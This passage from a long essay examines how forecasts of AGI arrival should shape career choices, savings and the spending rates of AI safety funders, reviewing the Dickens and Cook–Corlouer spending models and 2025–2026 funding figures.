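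Ord wants governments and the safety community to make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date, so that individuals can specialise. In his view, people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to spend a decade building an institution or gaining influence shouldn't give it up because AGI might come first. He thinks the mistake is to treat one date as certain and let everyone else plan for it too. So a student who sees all her friends leaving university for AI companies has some reason to stay, even if she agrees with them about the dates. Levin's calculation leaves out this reason because it ignores other people's choices. Levin does say that the field's current allocation may not be far from the one his weights imply.

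### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (April 2025) encouraged readers to check whether their plans fitted their own best guess about timelines, and suggested they consider work that produces results sooner, whatever problem they focus on. The organisation said that most of the very best ways to have an impact now come from helping AGI go well, but that not everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI.

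Its guide to acting on AGI gives rough defaults by age. People under 24 should typically focus on *career capital*, meaning skills, connections and credentials. Those over 30 should focus on using the skills they have, and those between 25 and 30 could do either. The right choice depends heavily on each person's opportunities. People with some work experience should usually spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and talking to people in the field, then apply for jobs. Most newcomers without experience will need one to three years to build a skill first.

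The guide also says that investing a year to become 30% more productive is "probably a good deal". By the formula above, it takes 4.3 years, including the training year, to get as much done as by starting work at once. The guide assumes that AGI might come in three to five years and that unusually good opportunities will continue for one to ten years afterwards, which gives people a total of 4 to 15 years. Over 4 years, someone who trains first gets slightly less done (3 × 1.3 = 3.9), and over 15 they get about a fifth more done (14 × 1.3 = 18.2). The advice is reasonable on those assumptions, but it depends on people still being able to help after AGI arrives. On Levin's adjusted weights, a year of training in 2027 would be slightly worse than starting work at once.

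The guide also argues that people will soon be able to direct hundreds of AI workers, so they will have far more leverage later. This is a good reason to learn to use AI well, but a weaker reason to wait. Everyone else will have AI workers too, so one person's share of the field's work may not grow.

By 2026, Todd was describing a quicker route into the field. A newcomer takes a crash course, picks a broad type of work, and asks people at the organisations she wants to join how she could best position herself for a job within three months. She then applies widely and uses any spare time to make something to show employers. Fellowships of three months to two years let people learn while they work, so they may not have to choose between working and training. Todd says that employers are especially short of people in operations, communications and policy, and that many of these jobs need no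 technical background.

He admits that many of the jobs are very competitive. People who get no offers should spend a year or two learning a useful skill wherever they can, for example at a startup or in government. They can also help from their existing jobs, by donating or explaining the issue to others.

There is little evidence on how well these strategies work. Todd says 80,000 Hours has seen many people make dramatic career changes within months, but he gives examples rather than success rates. He also says that people who took its advice to work on AI in about 2015 or 2016 are now often in senior positions at non-profits, safety teams and governments. The people he remembers are likely to be those who stayed and did well. A record of everyone who tried, including those who left the field, would help newcomers judge whether a three-month plan is realistic.

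### Keeping savings and qualifications

The 80,000 Hours guide tells everyone to make a backup plan in case AGI takes much longer or never comes. Even people who start work now can usually keep their savings and the chance to earn a qualification.

In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) advised people to build up significant savings because he expected AGI to make wages collapse. Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025) covers saving and investing alongside skills, resilience and a network of contacts. In his 2026 interview, Todd was less sure about wages. He described an Epoch AI economic model in which AI becomes able to do every economically important task in the early 2030s, but wages rise tenfold and crash only several years later. If people keep even 1% of tasks, wages never crash. In that case a young worker could do much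 of her saving later, when she earned more, though one hypothetical model is not enough to base a pension on.

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* argues for spending some savings now. Its first suggestion is to take the family trip to Italy. If AGI goes well, people will probably be so much richer in 2040 that today's savings will add little to their lives, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. The argument omits the possibility that AGI won't have arrived by 2040, which Ord gives nearly even odds.

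Someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and that it would make her savings useless, should value money set aside for after that date at 80% of its usual worth, the same discount Ord applies to his book. Saving for longer can still be worthwhile. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, money grows 1.8-fold in twelve years, so even with a 50% chance that it will be useless by then, each pound saved is worth 90p on average. It is reasonable to accept a small expected loss to avoid being poor if AGI comes late, since going short of money for years is much worse than having some left over.

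A commenter on *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* doubted that most readers could save enough to live on before AGI arrives. That is probably true, but smaller savings are still useful, whether AGI comes early or late. Six months' expenses would let someone leave her job, follow Todd's three-month route into AI safety, and support herself if nobody hired her. They would also make it easier to resign from an AI company that was behaving badly.

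In the discussion *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, one participant argued that savings matter more to people whose jobs AI may soon automate, but that being able to change direction quickly matters even more. Another, a computer science student, planned to insure himself against automation by buying shares in companies that might build AGI. The shares might rise if AI took his job, but they are a poor hedge for someone who already works in AI, because she could lose both her job and her savings if the industry crashed. They would also give a safety researcher a financial stake in the companies whose risks she is supposed to judge.

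The value of finishing a qualification depends on how much of it is left. Suppose a degree would make someone 30% more effective. A student with one year to go would need 4.3 years from now to make up for the time spent studying, while a student with three years to go would need 13. The first should probably finish unless she has an exceptional offer. The second has a stronger reason to leave for a good job, but she should ask her university for a leave of absence before she withdraws, so that she can go back if AGI is late or she dislikes the work.

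## Models of how fast funders should spend

Foundations face much the same choice as students. Money they save earns returns and can pay for more safety work later, but it is useless for that purpose if AGI arrives first. A funder's *spending schedule* is the share of its capital that it spends each year.

Suppose a funder earns 5% a year after inflation and thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, or about 4.4% in each year. If she saves $100 for a year, she will have $105 and a 95.6% chance of still being able to use it, which is worth $100.40 on average, so she gains almost nothing by waiting. If she thought AGI had a 30% chance of arriving within five years, the saved $100 would be worth only about $98 on average, and she would do better to spend it now.

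If she went by that comparison alone, she would spend either all her money this year or none of it. Because returns diminish, she should spread her spending over several years, and she needs a model to work out how many.

### Dickens's model

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021), Michael Dickens asked whether mathematics supports the intuition that shorter timelines call for faster spending. He imagined one group that controls all the money for AI safety and decides once a decade how much to spend on research, investing the rest. Nobody knows when AGI will come or how much research would make it safe, so he used a skewed probability distribution for each. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before the group has funded enough research. Otherwise, humanity survives and the group can spend its remaining money on other good causes.

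If the median date for AGI is 2050, which Dickens took from a review of expert surveys, the group's spending should peak at about 3% of its capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the group should spend 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median is a hundred years away, it should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Shorter timelines do justify faster spending, as intuition suggests, but even a ten-year median doesn't justify spending more than 5% a year.

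These rates are low partly because the group values the money it has left, and Dickens set that value equal to the logarithm of the amount. Suppose the group has $1,000 million and a 50% chance of success. Spending half the money would reduce the value of surviving from 6.9 (the logarithm of 1,000) to 6.2, so it would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success to at least 56%. A group that cared only about survival would spend the money for any improvement in that chance. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value. The best rates were then much higher, and in some conditions the best choice was to spend everything at once.

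The size of this effect depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The logarithm of 1 is zero, which is also the value assigned to extinction, so a group that measures its money in millions of dollars treats having $1 million left as no better than extinction. If it measured in dollars, raising the chance of success to 52% would be enough.

One reader objected that a safe AGI would make the future so valuable that a foundation's leftover money would hardly matter. Dickens replied that he had no well-formed views about the world after AGI. He had kept the later version because it gave a stronger result, that shorter timelines sped up spending even when the group had something else to spend money on. The objection seems right for anyone who mainly wants to prevent extinction, and his spending rates are probably too low for them.

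In response to another reader, Dickens also modelled labour, which can go to *direct work*, such as safety research, or *capacity-building*, such as training and recruiting people who will do more later. He tried a case in which capacity-building returned 20% a year, the field began with 1% of the labour it needed, and the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan was to do only capacity-building until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. This would leave humanity with no protection in the half of cases where AGI came before 2050. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly, but the result shows how strongly fast growth and a difficult problem can favour waiting.

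### Cook and Corlouer's model in its simplest form

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a more detailed model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). Their single funder gives leftover money no value and tries only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. (In a later comment, Cook guessed that money would most likely be useless after AGI, because humans would have lost control or the world would have become too strange.)

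The simplest version has three equations:

*M′ = rM − x*

*R′ = x^η*

*U = ∫ p(t) / (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀))) dt*

*M* is the funder's money, *R* is the stock of safety research, and the prime marks how fast each changes. Money grows at the rate *r* and shrinks by the amount spent, *x*. Spending adds *x^η* to the research. In the third equation, *p(t)* is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, and the fraction is the chance of success if it arrives then. The fraction follows an S-shaped curve, so extra research helps most when the outcome is in doubt. *R₀* is the amount of research that gives even odds, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. Multiplying the density by the chance of success and adding up over all dates gives *U*, the overall chance of success. The funder chooses *x* in each year to make *U* as large as possible.

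The third equation therefore weights each date by both its probability and its leverage, as Forethought advises.

In the example, *η* is 0.3, so doubling a year's spending adds only 23% to the research it buys. A funder who spreads $100 million evenly over two years gets 62% more research than one who spends it all in a single year.

Where the success curve is roughly straight, the best schedule for this simple version follows a rule:

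*yearly growth in spending = (r − h) / (1 − η)*

Here *h* is the chance that AGI arrives in the coming year if it hasn't arrived already. If a funder's money grows by 8.5% a year and *h* is 4.4%, her spending should rise by about 6% a year. If *h* is 20%, her spending should fall by about 15% a year, so she spends most of the money early. If *h* never changed, she would spend about 3% of her remaining capital each year when *h* is 4.4% and 25% when it is 20%.

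The rule fails at the flat bottom of the curve, where a funder may need to save until she can afford to reach the steep part. But if AGI is likely to arrive before her savings have grown, she may need to spend very fast instead.

### Adding influence, competition and depreciation

Safety research does no good if the companies building AGI ignore it, so Cook and Corlouer added a second stock, *influence*. It covers personal connections as well as laws. With the inputs they chose, the two stocks change as follows:

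*R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R*

*I′ = y^0.2 × I^0.3 × c(t) − 0.25I*

Now *x* is spending on research and *y* on influence. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as it goes out of date. Influence loses value at 25% a year, so half of it is gone in less than three years. It fades this quickly because the companies that listen to safety researchers may fall behind others. The *I^0.3* term makes new influence cheaper for those who already have some, since people who have earned trust get more chances to be heard.

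The factor *c(t)* stands for competition. As more groups try to sway AI developers, the same money buys less influence. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a given sum bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2% as much. Because of diminishing returns, doubling the spending on influence adds only 15% to the amount gained. A funder would therefore have to spend 32 times as much to make up for a halving of *c(t)*, and investments don't grow nearly fast enough to cover that.

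The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness, which replaces *R* in the success curve. One setting controls how well research can substitute for influence. If they are poor substitutes, a funder with plenty of research and hardly any influence is badly prepared. The full model also discounts success by 2% for each year it takes, because another catastrophe might make the work pointless first.

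The full description of the model contains two misprints that would affect anyone rebuilding it. The success function is missing its reciprocal, so the "chance" of success would exceed 100% and would fall as people prepared more. The function is correct in the simplest version of the model. The influence equation has the wrong sign for the stated rate of depreciation, which would make influence grow by itself.

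The larger problem is the roughly 40 inputs. Cook estimated them, and said he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more".

### The best spending rates

Cook and Corlouer tested three medians and three levels of difficulty. In the easy, medium and hard cases, the chance of success would have been 25%, 10% and 4% if AGI had arrived in 2022. The harder cases also had flatter success curves. In the table, the first figure is roughly the share of capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is how much this raises the overall chance of success compared with always spending 4% a year, half on research and half on influence.

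| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (12.3%) | 8% (5.85%) | 5% (1.55%) |

The gains are relative. If spending 4% a year gave a 20% chance of success, a gain of 14.9% would raise it to 23%. (The accompanying text puts the gain at around 30% for medium difficulty and a 2040 median, which doesn't match the 14.9% in its own table. It also gives the lowest rate, for the hard case with a 2050 median, as both 5% and 6.5%.)

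In the table, a harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030, because the funder has no time to save up and starts far from the steep part of the curve. When AGI is likely to come around 2050, a harder problem calls for slower spending, because her money can grow for two decades before she makes her attempt.

At the time, funders of work on AI risk were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, so all nine cases suggested spending faster. The simpler policy of spending just the returns, which keeps capital constant, does only about 5–15% worse than the best schedule. The model assumes that funders' capital was growing by 20% a year in 2022, so this policy would also have meant spending far more than 3%.

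Cook later accounted for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs at once by repeatedly drawing them at random. The best fixed rate was then 4–6% a year. If the funder could change her rate once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. These figures are rough because he used few samples, but they are probably a better guide than any single cell of the table, since nobody knows which cell is right.

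One reader was unsure whether to welcome an easy gain of up to 35% or suspect that something was wrong, because lowering the bar for grants that far seemed clearly a terrible idea. The model assumes an endless supply of projects, each a little worse than the last, but funders might run out of projects that do any good, or get a reputation for wasting money. At 12% a year, a funder with $4 billion would spend $480 million, whereas Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. The model leaves out the several years funders would need to find and train grantees before increasing their spending that much.

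### Betting on an early or a late arrival

A funder should sometimes spend quickly even if her median date for AGI is 2050. In Cook and Corlouer's model, this happens when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either fades quickly or quickly becomes expensive. In their example, preparedness falls to zero if her stock of either research or influence does, so she has to keep buying influence whatever it costs.

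Rising prices give a funder a reason to buy influence early, but influence depreciates, so early purchases help mainly if AGI arrives early. On Cook's inputs, only about 14% of the influence bought in 2022 would be left by 2030, and almost none by 2050. Cook and Corlouer wanted more research into this bet on an early arrival because funders can make it only while influence is cheap. In one version of the paper, they added that the best time to make it might already have passed.

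It is rarer for a funder whose median is 2030 to have reason to save for a late arrival. She should do so if success looks almost impossible now but would become likely after a few decades of preparation, her discount rate is low, and influence stays fairly cheap or matters little. In the paper's example, the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 was 0.1%, the discount rate was 0.5% a year, and research could largely replace influence. This is the pessimist's reason for preparing for a late arrival, applied to money. It works only if she can eventually reach the steep part of the curve. If no amount of spending this century would get her there, she should spend at a steadier rate.

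How fast she should spend also depends on how much money she has, for the same reason. If she had ten times as much, she could go straight to the steep part of the curve and should spend a larger share each year, whereas if she had a tenth as much, she should save. A small foundation's size isn't a reason for it to save, because its grants add to everyone else's and the relevant amount is what the whole field can spend.

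### A warning period before AGI

A funder might learn that AGI is close while she still has time to act. Cook and Corlouer call this a "fire alarm". When it sounds, she knows exactly how far away AGI is and can spend a fixed share of her remaining money on last-minute research and influence.

They guessed that the period would last six months, because a leading company might build AGI and hold it back for safety reasons until a less careful rival caught up roughly six months later. They also guessed that the funder could spend only 10% of her money in that time, since she might doubt the alarm, struggle to sell her investments, or be unable to make grants fast enough. A period like this raised the overall chance of success by 36%, and a year's warning in which she could spend 20% of her money raised it by 56%.

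The effect of a warning period on the best rate of spending beforehand is less clear. In the original results it raised the rate, which surprised the authors, who speculated that it acted like having more money to start with. But Cook later wrote that his random simulations, which included a warning period, would probably have favoured faster spending without one. He also said that the main results, which leave the period out, would probably be too high if there were many good things to buy during it. Both comments suggest that a warning period can lower the best rate, which is more intuitive, because savings are worth more to a funder who expects a chance to use them at the end.

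Money might be especially useful in the last months if AI could by then do safety research that funders could pay for. Cook thought the model's warning period could crudely represent this, provided automated science came predictably just before AGI. But by then other people might be panicking, and companies might have shut outsiders out. Funders are also unlikely to get a warning as clear as the one in the model. METR's November report on Anthropic moved some forecasts by years and others hardly at all, so nobody could tell from it exactly how long was left.

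### Trammell's criticisms

After a quick skim of the work, the economist Philip Trammell, who had built his own models of how patient philanthropists should spend, thought it was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of the budget has to consider how other funders will respond, which makes the problem a game that soon becomes too complicated to solve. Trammell had used a simple game in his own work, and said this was partly why he had reached different conclusions.

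The best spending rate for one funder can differ greatly from the best rate for the field. Suppose the field should spend $200 million this year and other funders will spend $150 million regardless of what the remaining funder does. She should spend $50 million, even if that is a far smaller share of her capital than the field should spend of its total. If the others would cut their grants by a dollar for each dollar she added, her early spending would only make their money last longer.

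Cook accepted the point but thought that one big funder was a good enough approximation. His reasons were that the people funding work on AI risk share a goal and that, he guessed, their work didn't do much to change how AI companies behaved. The shared goal is a reasonable justification when funders talk to one another and agree about timelines, but a weaker one when they disagree. A funder who expects AGI in 2045 may hold back because she knows that others are spending as if it will come in 2030.

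Trammell also thought the model contained mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. His example was that the value of spending during the warning period, compared with spending before it, depended on the units of money, which should make no difference. Cook and Corlouer had represented poorer returns in that period by a smaller exponent, cutting it from 0.3 to 0.05 for research. If a funder spends $500 million and counts in millions, this reduces the research she gets from 500^0.3 = 6.5 units to 500^0.05 = 1.4. If she counts in billions, it increases the research from 0.5^0.3 = 0.81 units to 0.5^0.05 = 0.97.

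Cook replied that the error didn't affect the main results because they left out the warning period. He had also counted in millions and started with thousands of them, so the smaller exponent did lower the returns as he intended. He proposed keeping the same exponent throughout and multiplying by a constant in the warning period, which would remove the problem. He later commented that he hadn't recalculated the results with a corrected version.

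Given Cook's reply, this mistake doesn't affect the table of spending rates, but it does affect the 36% and 56% gains from a warning period, which would have been different with another unit of money. Cook also said he had not yet gone through the other errors Trammell pointed out, so the main results may have other problems.

### What a better forecast is worth

If the best spending rate depends so much on when AGI arrives, funders might want to pay for better forecasts. Cook (2022) used the model to estimate how much better forecasts would help, in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*. He compared a short forecast (median 2027) with the Metaculus forecast at the time (median 2039). He found the best schedule for each forecast, then calculated how well it would do if the other forecast were right. The table shows the overall chance of success at medium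 difficulty, after discounting.

| Schedule designed for | If the 2027 median is right | If the 2039 median is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 median | 21.3% | 12.7% |
| 2039 median | 17.8% | 17.2% |

A funder who is wrongly sure of the later forecast can raise her chance of success by 20% by switching to the faster schedule. One who is wrongly sure of the short forecast can raise hers by 35% by slowing down. Being too confident that AGI will come early is therefore the worse mistake. Cook's summary seems to have swapped the gains, giving 40% for correcting the first mistake and 20% for the second. The table matches his analysis and a second model of his, in which people choose between direct work and capacity-building. In that model, the gains are 18% for correcting the first mistake and 45% for the second.

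The asymmetry makes sense because the faster schedule leaves little money for the 2030s and 2040s, while the slower one still spends a good deal early on. It may be even larger in practice, because a funder can't get back money she has already spent, but if she has been spending slowly she can speed up when she sees AGI approaching, though influence may have become expensive by then.

If she had to choose between these two schedules, she should prefer the faster one only if she gave the short forecast more than a 56% chance of being right. At a 20% credence, the slower schedule gives her a 17.3% chance of success and the faster one 14.4%. This is a case where an unlikely early arrival doesn't deserve extra weight, at least for deciding how fast to spend. (The slower schedule would still have meant spending much faster than funders did in 2022.)

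These figures also put an upper limit on the value of a perfect forecast, although no one can provide one. If the funder with a 20% credence could find out which forecast was right before choosing a schedule, her average chance of success would rise from 17.3% to 18.0%, a relative improvement of 4%. Her actual gain would be slightly smaller, because a schedule between the two would already give her a little more than a 17.3% chance. In the original model, 10% more money had a similar effect, so certainty about the date might be worth a few hundred million dollars to a funder with $4 billion.

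Small improvements in a forecast are worth far less. Cook found that changing one's credence in the short forecast by less than ten percentage points brought little or no gain, and that even a move from 40% to 60% hardly mattered. This is to be expected near the best spending schedule, where the loss from a mistake typically grows with the square of its size, so a mistake a tenth as large does about a hundredth of the damage.

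So a funder has little reason to argue over whether an early arrival has a 15% or a 20% chance, and more reason to check a forecast that would change her mind completely. Cook thought such checks were most valuable for people already convinced of short timelines who are giving up future money or skills because of them.

He also argued that the field was spending too slowly even for the later forecast, so it should spend faster whichever forecast it believed. That argument depends both on the level of the spending rates, which Trammell had questioned, and on the difference between them.

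### Which results survive new inputs

The model's funding figures date from October 2022. Cook and Corlouer estimated that people in effective altruism had $32.3 billion, of which at least $4 billion would go to AI risk. More than half of the total, $17 billion, was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which collapsed in November 2022.

Without him, the total was $15.3 billion, and the money for AI risk would have fallen by about half if its share of the total stayed the same. In their own test, halving the money cut the overall chance of success by 31%. This loss is about twice what a funder with a median AGI date of 2040 could gain by choosing the best spending schedule over spending a fixed 4%.

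The growth rate was also too high. Cook and Corlouer based it on a rise from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in mid-2022, which they put at 21% a year. Over seven years, that rise works out to about 18% a year, or about 6% without Bankman-Fried's money. Such growth also comes partly from new donors, who don't arrive sooner when an existing funder saves. Cook and Corlouer did some preliminary tests with new donors and doubted that including them would change their advice much.

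They also tried a growth rate of 5%, which they called highly pessimistic but which turned out to be close to the actual rate. The best spending rates were then lower, though still above 5% and above what funders were actually spending. This is odd because, under the simple rule, slower growth is a reason to spend a larger share now. The likely explanation is that a funder who expects less money is further from the steep part of the success curve. With other inputs, slower growth could raise or lower the best rates.

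The dates also need updating. The three medians were about 8, 18 and 28 years away in 2022, which would mean 2034, 2044 and 2054 for someone deciding now. Ord's median of 2038 falls between the first two. Greenblatt's median of 2031 for automated AI research is earlier than all three, and about as far away now as Cook's short forecast was in December 2022. Cook said he hoped to redo the work assuming less money and shorter forecasts. Having less money would tend to slow spending, while shorter forecasts would tend to speed it up.

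The percentages in the 2022 table are therefore no longer usable. The finding that small changes in a forecast hardly matter should hold for almost any inputs, because it depends on the funder already being near the best schedule. The link between shorter timelines and faster spending is also fairly secure, since it appears in both models and fails only when early success is nearly impossible.

The claim that a few per cent a year is too slow is less secure. For a funder with a median AGI date of 2050, the best rate is about 3% in Dickens's model and 10% in Cook and Corlouer's at medium difficulty. Part of the gap arises because Dickens values leftover money, and part because Cook and Corlouer added influence to their model. Both models leave out safety research that other people would pay for anyway, which Cook and Corlouer considered their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines.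 Including that research would strengthen the case for spending while the field is small.

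## How funders act on timelines in practice

In August 2026 Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $352 million to AI safety, compared with the $80 million it spent on AI risk in all of 2021. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, gave the August figure in the foundation's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. She reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover technical safety research, security, and recruiting and training people.

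Oehlsen says many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and her own timelines have shortened too. She is uncertain, and thinks most of the foundation's work is worth doing even if AGI comes late. She also expects other donors to contribute much more money. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so she thinks money they receive today is worth more than money in two years.

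Funders who expect new donors have a reason to spend quickly regardless of when AGI arrives. Even a funder who followed Taylor and MacAskill's advice to plan for about 2035 might want to pay for new organisations now, so that they are large enough to use the new donors' money when it comes.

Coefficient Giving had sounded less sure in March, when Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) described a "diversified approach" of supporting work useful across many possible futures. Berger admitted that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much better than he had. He warned that AI grants might not grow dramatically in 2026, because his staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that would grow in 2027 and 2028. But by September the foundation was on course to almost triple its AI grants.

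Most of Coefficient Giving's AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across arrival dates. A separate team, which Claire Zabel started in 2025, works out what to do if transformative AI comes within the next few years. Ord recommends a similar division of labour. Oehlsen doesn't say how much money goes to each, so we can't tell from her account whether the share of funding for an early arrival is larger than the probability of one.

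### Other foundations, governments and AI fortunes

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, estimates what the main private funders gave in 2025 and would give in 2026. The table shows the largest funders.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
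| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

The totals are about $535 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are guesses based on public information, and some money may be counted in more than one row. The Longview forecast is double the amount Longview moved in the first half of the year. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Oehlsen's because the bulletin defines AI safety differently.

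These totals leave out government spending on safety work, such as the budgets of the American and British AI safety institutes. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, praises both institutes for their testing of models.

Some of these funders also discuss timing. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* can pay for urgent projects, and supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, up to September 2025. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation contrasts the decades people took to make electricity safe with the few years they may have for AI. The foundation was then finalising more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants, a category that includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. It expected to spend over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year and $25 billion "in the years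 ahead", a rather open-ended schedule given the urgency of Zaremba's argument.

Far more money may follow. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion on 9 July 2026, Berger put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and donors from Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion, about half of it the foundation's. Anthropic's seven founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated in March that these pledges were worth $37.8 billion if the company was worth $380 billion. According to Fortune (2026), its valuation had reached $965 billion by June, which would raise the pledges to about $96 billion.

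No one knows how fast these donors will give. Berger thought 10% a year, or $40 billion, was "not a crazy assumption". The political theorist Rob Reich replied that in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich tended to give only about 1–1.5% a year, which would be $4–6 billion here. He thought people who expect AGI within 10 or 20 years had a much stronger reason to give quickly, since charity might have fewer uses in a world of abundance. If these donors invest the money and wait, they will be acting as if AGI were a long way off.

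The money may also never come. *What if the third wave is a puddle* observes that some people already treat it as nearly certain. Non-profits made the same mistake with the grants FTX promised before it collapsed.

### Why a large sum is hard to spend in two years

If each person working on AI safety costs $300,000 a year, including salary and support, the $1.8 billion in funding expected in 2026 would pay for 6,000 people. The field had about 1,100 in 2025, and at its recent growth of 40% a year, it would take about five years to reach 6,000. Funders can spend some of the remaining money on computing power and higher salaries, but more money won't immediately produce experienced managers.

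Berger's letter gives an example of how long this takes. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a student-run summer programme that became MATS, a training scheme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. Now, seven years after the grant, it runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

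Funders also need people to vet each project. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving from May 2026, says that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. If the foundation hires one person fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. The shortage could be worse at the OpenAI Foundation. The funder bulletin lists only two people working on AI safety grants there, compared with 70 at Coefficient Giving, and those two would each have to give away $125 million.

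One reader of the post, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, didn't see why money had to sit idle. He could name five well-known groups that could each use another $10 million. The post's author replied that such groups might want money from other funders, have recently received a grant, or be waiting in the queue. The extra money might also do some good, but less than the foundation requires. He expected new staff to spend much of their time working out which organisations were missing and finding people to found them, which takes far longer than judging applications.

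A funder could give $50 million to famous organisations in an afternoon, but she would soon run out of uses better than saving the money. Caleb Parikh, who ran the Long-Term Future Fund until it closed in 2026, doubts that more hours of evaluation would do the most to help funders spend billions well. In *Closing the LTFF*, he puts more weight on the field's ability to notice important ideas that others have missed, and he thinks full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that ability.

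The post was meant to attract applicants, which was a reason to stress the shortage. Three months later the foundation committed $352 million in one month, after shortening its investigations and letting most grants go ahead with the approval of one person besides the investigator. Some of the delay evidently came from the foundation's own procedures. It will take years to find out whether quicker vetting lets through worse projects.

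### Ways to raise the limit

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is an open call for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. The foundation also uses talent scouts and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. Berger writes in the letter that an earlier open call, for technical research, helped raise spending in that area from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. But reviewing applications to open calls takes staff time, and the foundation later closed one so that its staff could recruit founders.

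Smaller funders pay to get projects started. EA Funds has launched a Transformative AI Fund that typically makes grants below $150,000. It argues that whether anyone tries an idea often depends on $25,000, and that later donors will need the organisations these grants create. The fund expects most of its grants to return little or nothing. It began with only about $1 million. Lightcone Commons plans larger rounds roughly every three months, starting with one of $15–25 million.

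Judging by the history of MATS, seed grants will mostly increase what the field can absorb in the 2030s. To prepare for AGI by 2028, funders need recipients who can expand immediately. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and salaries. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A prominent leader can sometimes shorten a new organisation's early years. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the foundation approved $10 million for him to set up an institute.

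A funder can also keep a reserve for the last months before AGI. If she could spend only 10% of it in that time, as Cook and Corlouer guessed, a $10 billion reserve would pay for $1 billion of work. She could raise that share by holding assets she can sell within days, agreeing beforehand what evidence would justify spending the money, and booking computing power for AI workers in advance. Oehlsen's post mentions no such reserve, although the foundation's donors could still spend whatever money they have left by then.

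### Shares that pay off if AGI comes early

Some investors try to hold assets whose value depends on when AGI arrives. Forethought points out that shares in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if AGI comes early. If it comes late, the shares may have crashed in an AI slump, or other companies may have overtaken today's leaders.

Investing in AI shares looks attractive to a funder who thinks money does more good if AGI comes early. Suppose she has $100 million, gives an early arrival a 20% chance, and thinks each dollar does three times as much good in that case. In AI shares, her money would grow to $500 million if AGI came early and shrink to $50 million if it came late. In a diversified fund, it would grow to $120 million either way. The shares would then do as much expected good as $340 million spent if AGI comes late (0.2 × 3 × 500 + 0.8 × 50), compared with $168 million for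 the diversified fund (0.2 × 3 × 120 + 0.8 × 120).

If she can find good uses for only $100 million before an early AGI, the value of the shares falls to 100 (0.2 × 3 × 100 + 0.8 × 50), while the diversified fund is still worth 156. The shares would bring in more money than she could use if AGI came early, and leave her with little in the more likely case that it came later. They are the better investment only if she can usefully spend more than about $213 million before an early arrival.

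A funder who holds shares in an AI company may be able to start hiring while there is still time, because share prices can rise well before AGI arrives. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion in four months of 2026. But the funder would have to sell some shares after a rise like that, and many of Anthropic's employees have been reluctant to sell theirs. Transformer reported in March that would-be buyers were struggling to find sellers.

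The field already has an enormous bet on these companies, since Berger's $400 billion depends on the value of just two of them. If AI valuations crash and AGI comes late, much of that money will vanish while the need for long-term work remains. This is a good reason for a foundation with other wealth to avoid investing it in AI, so that it still has money if other donors lose theirs.

### Conflicts of interest and faster AI development

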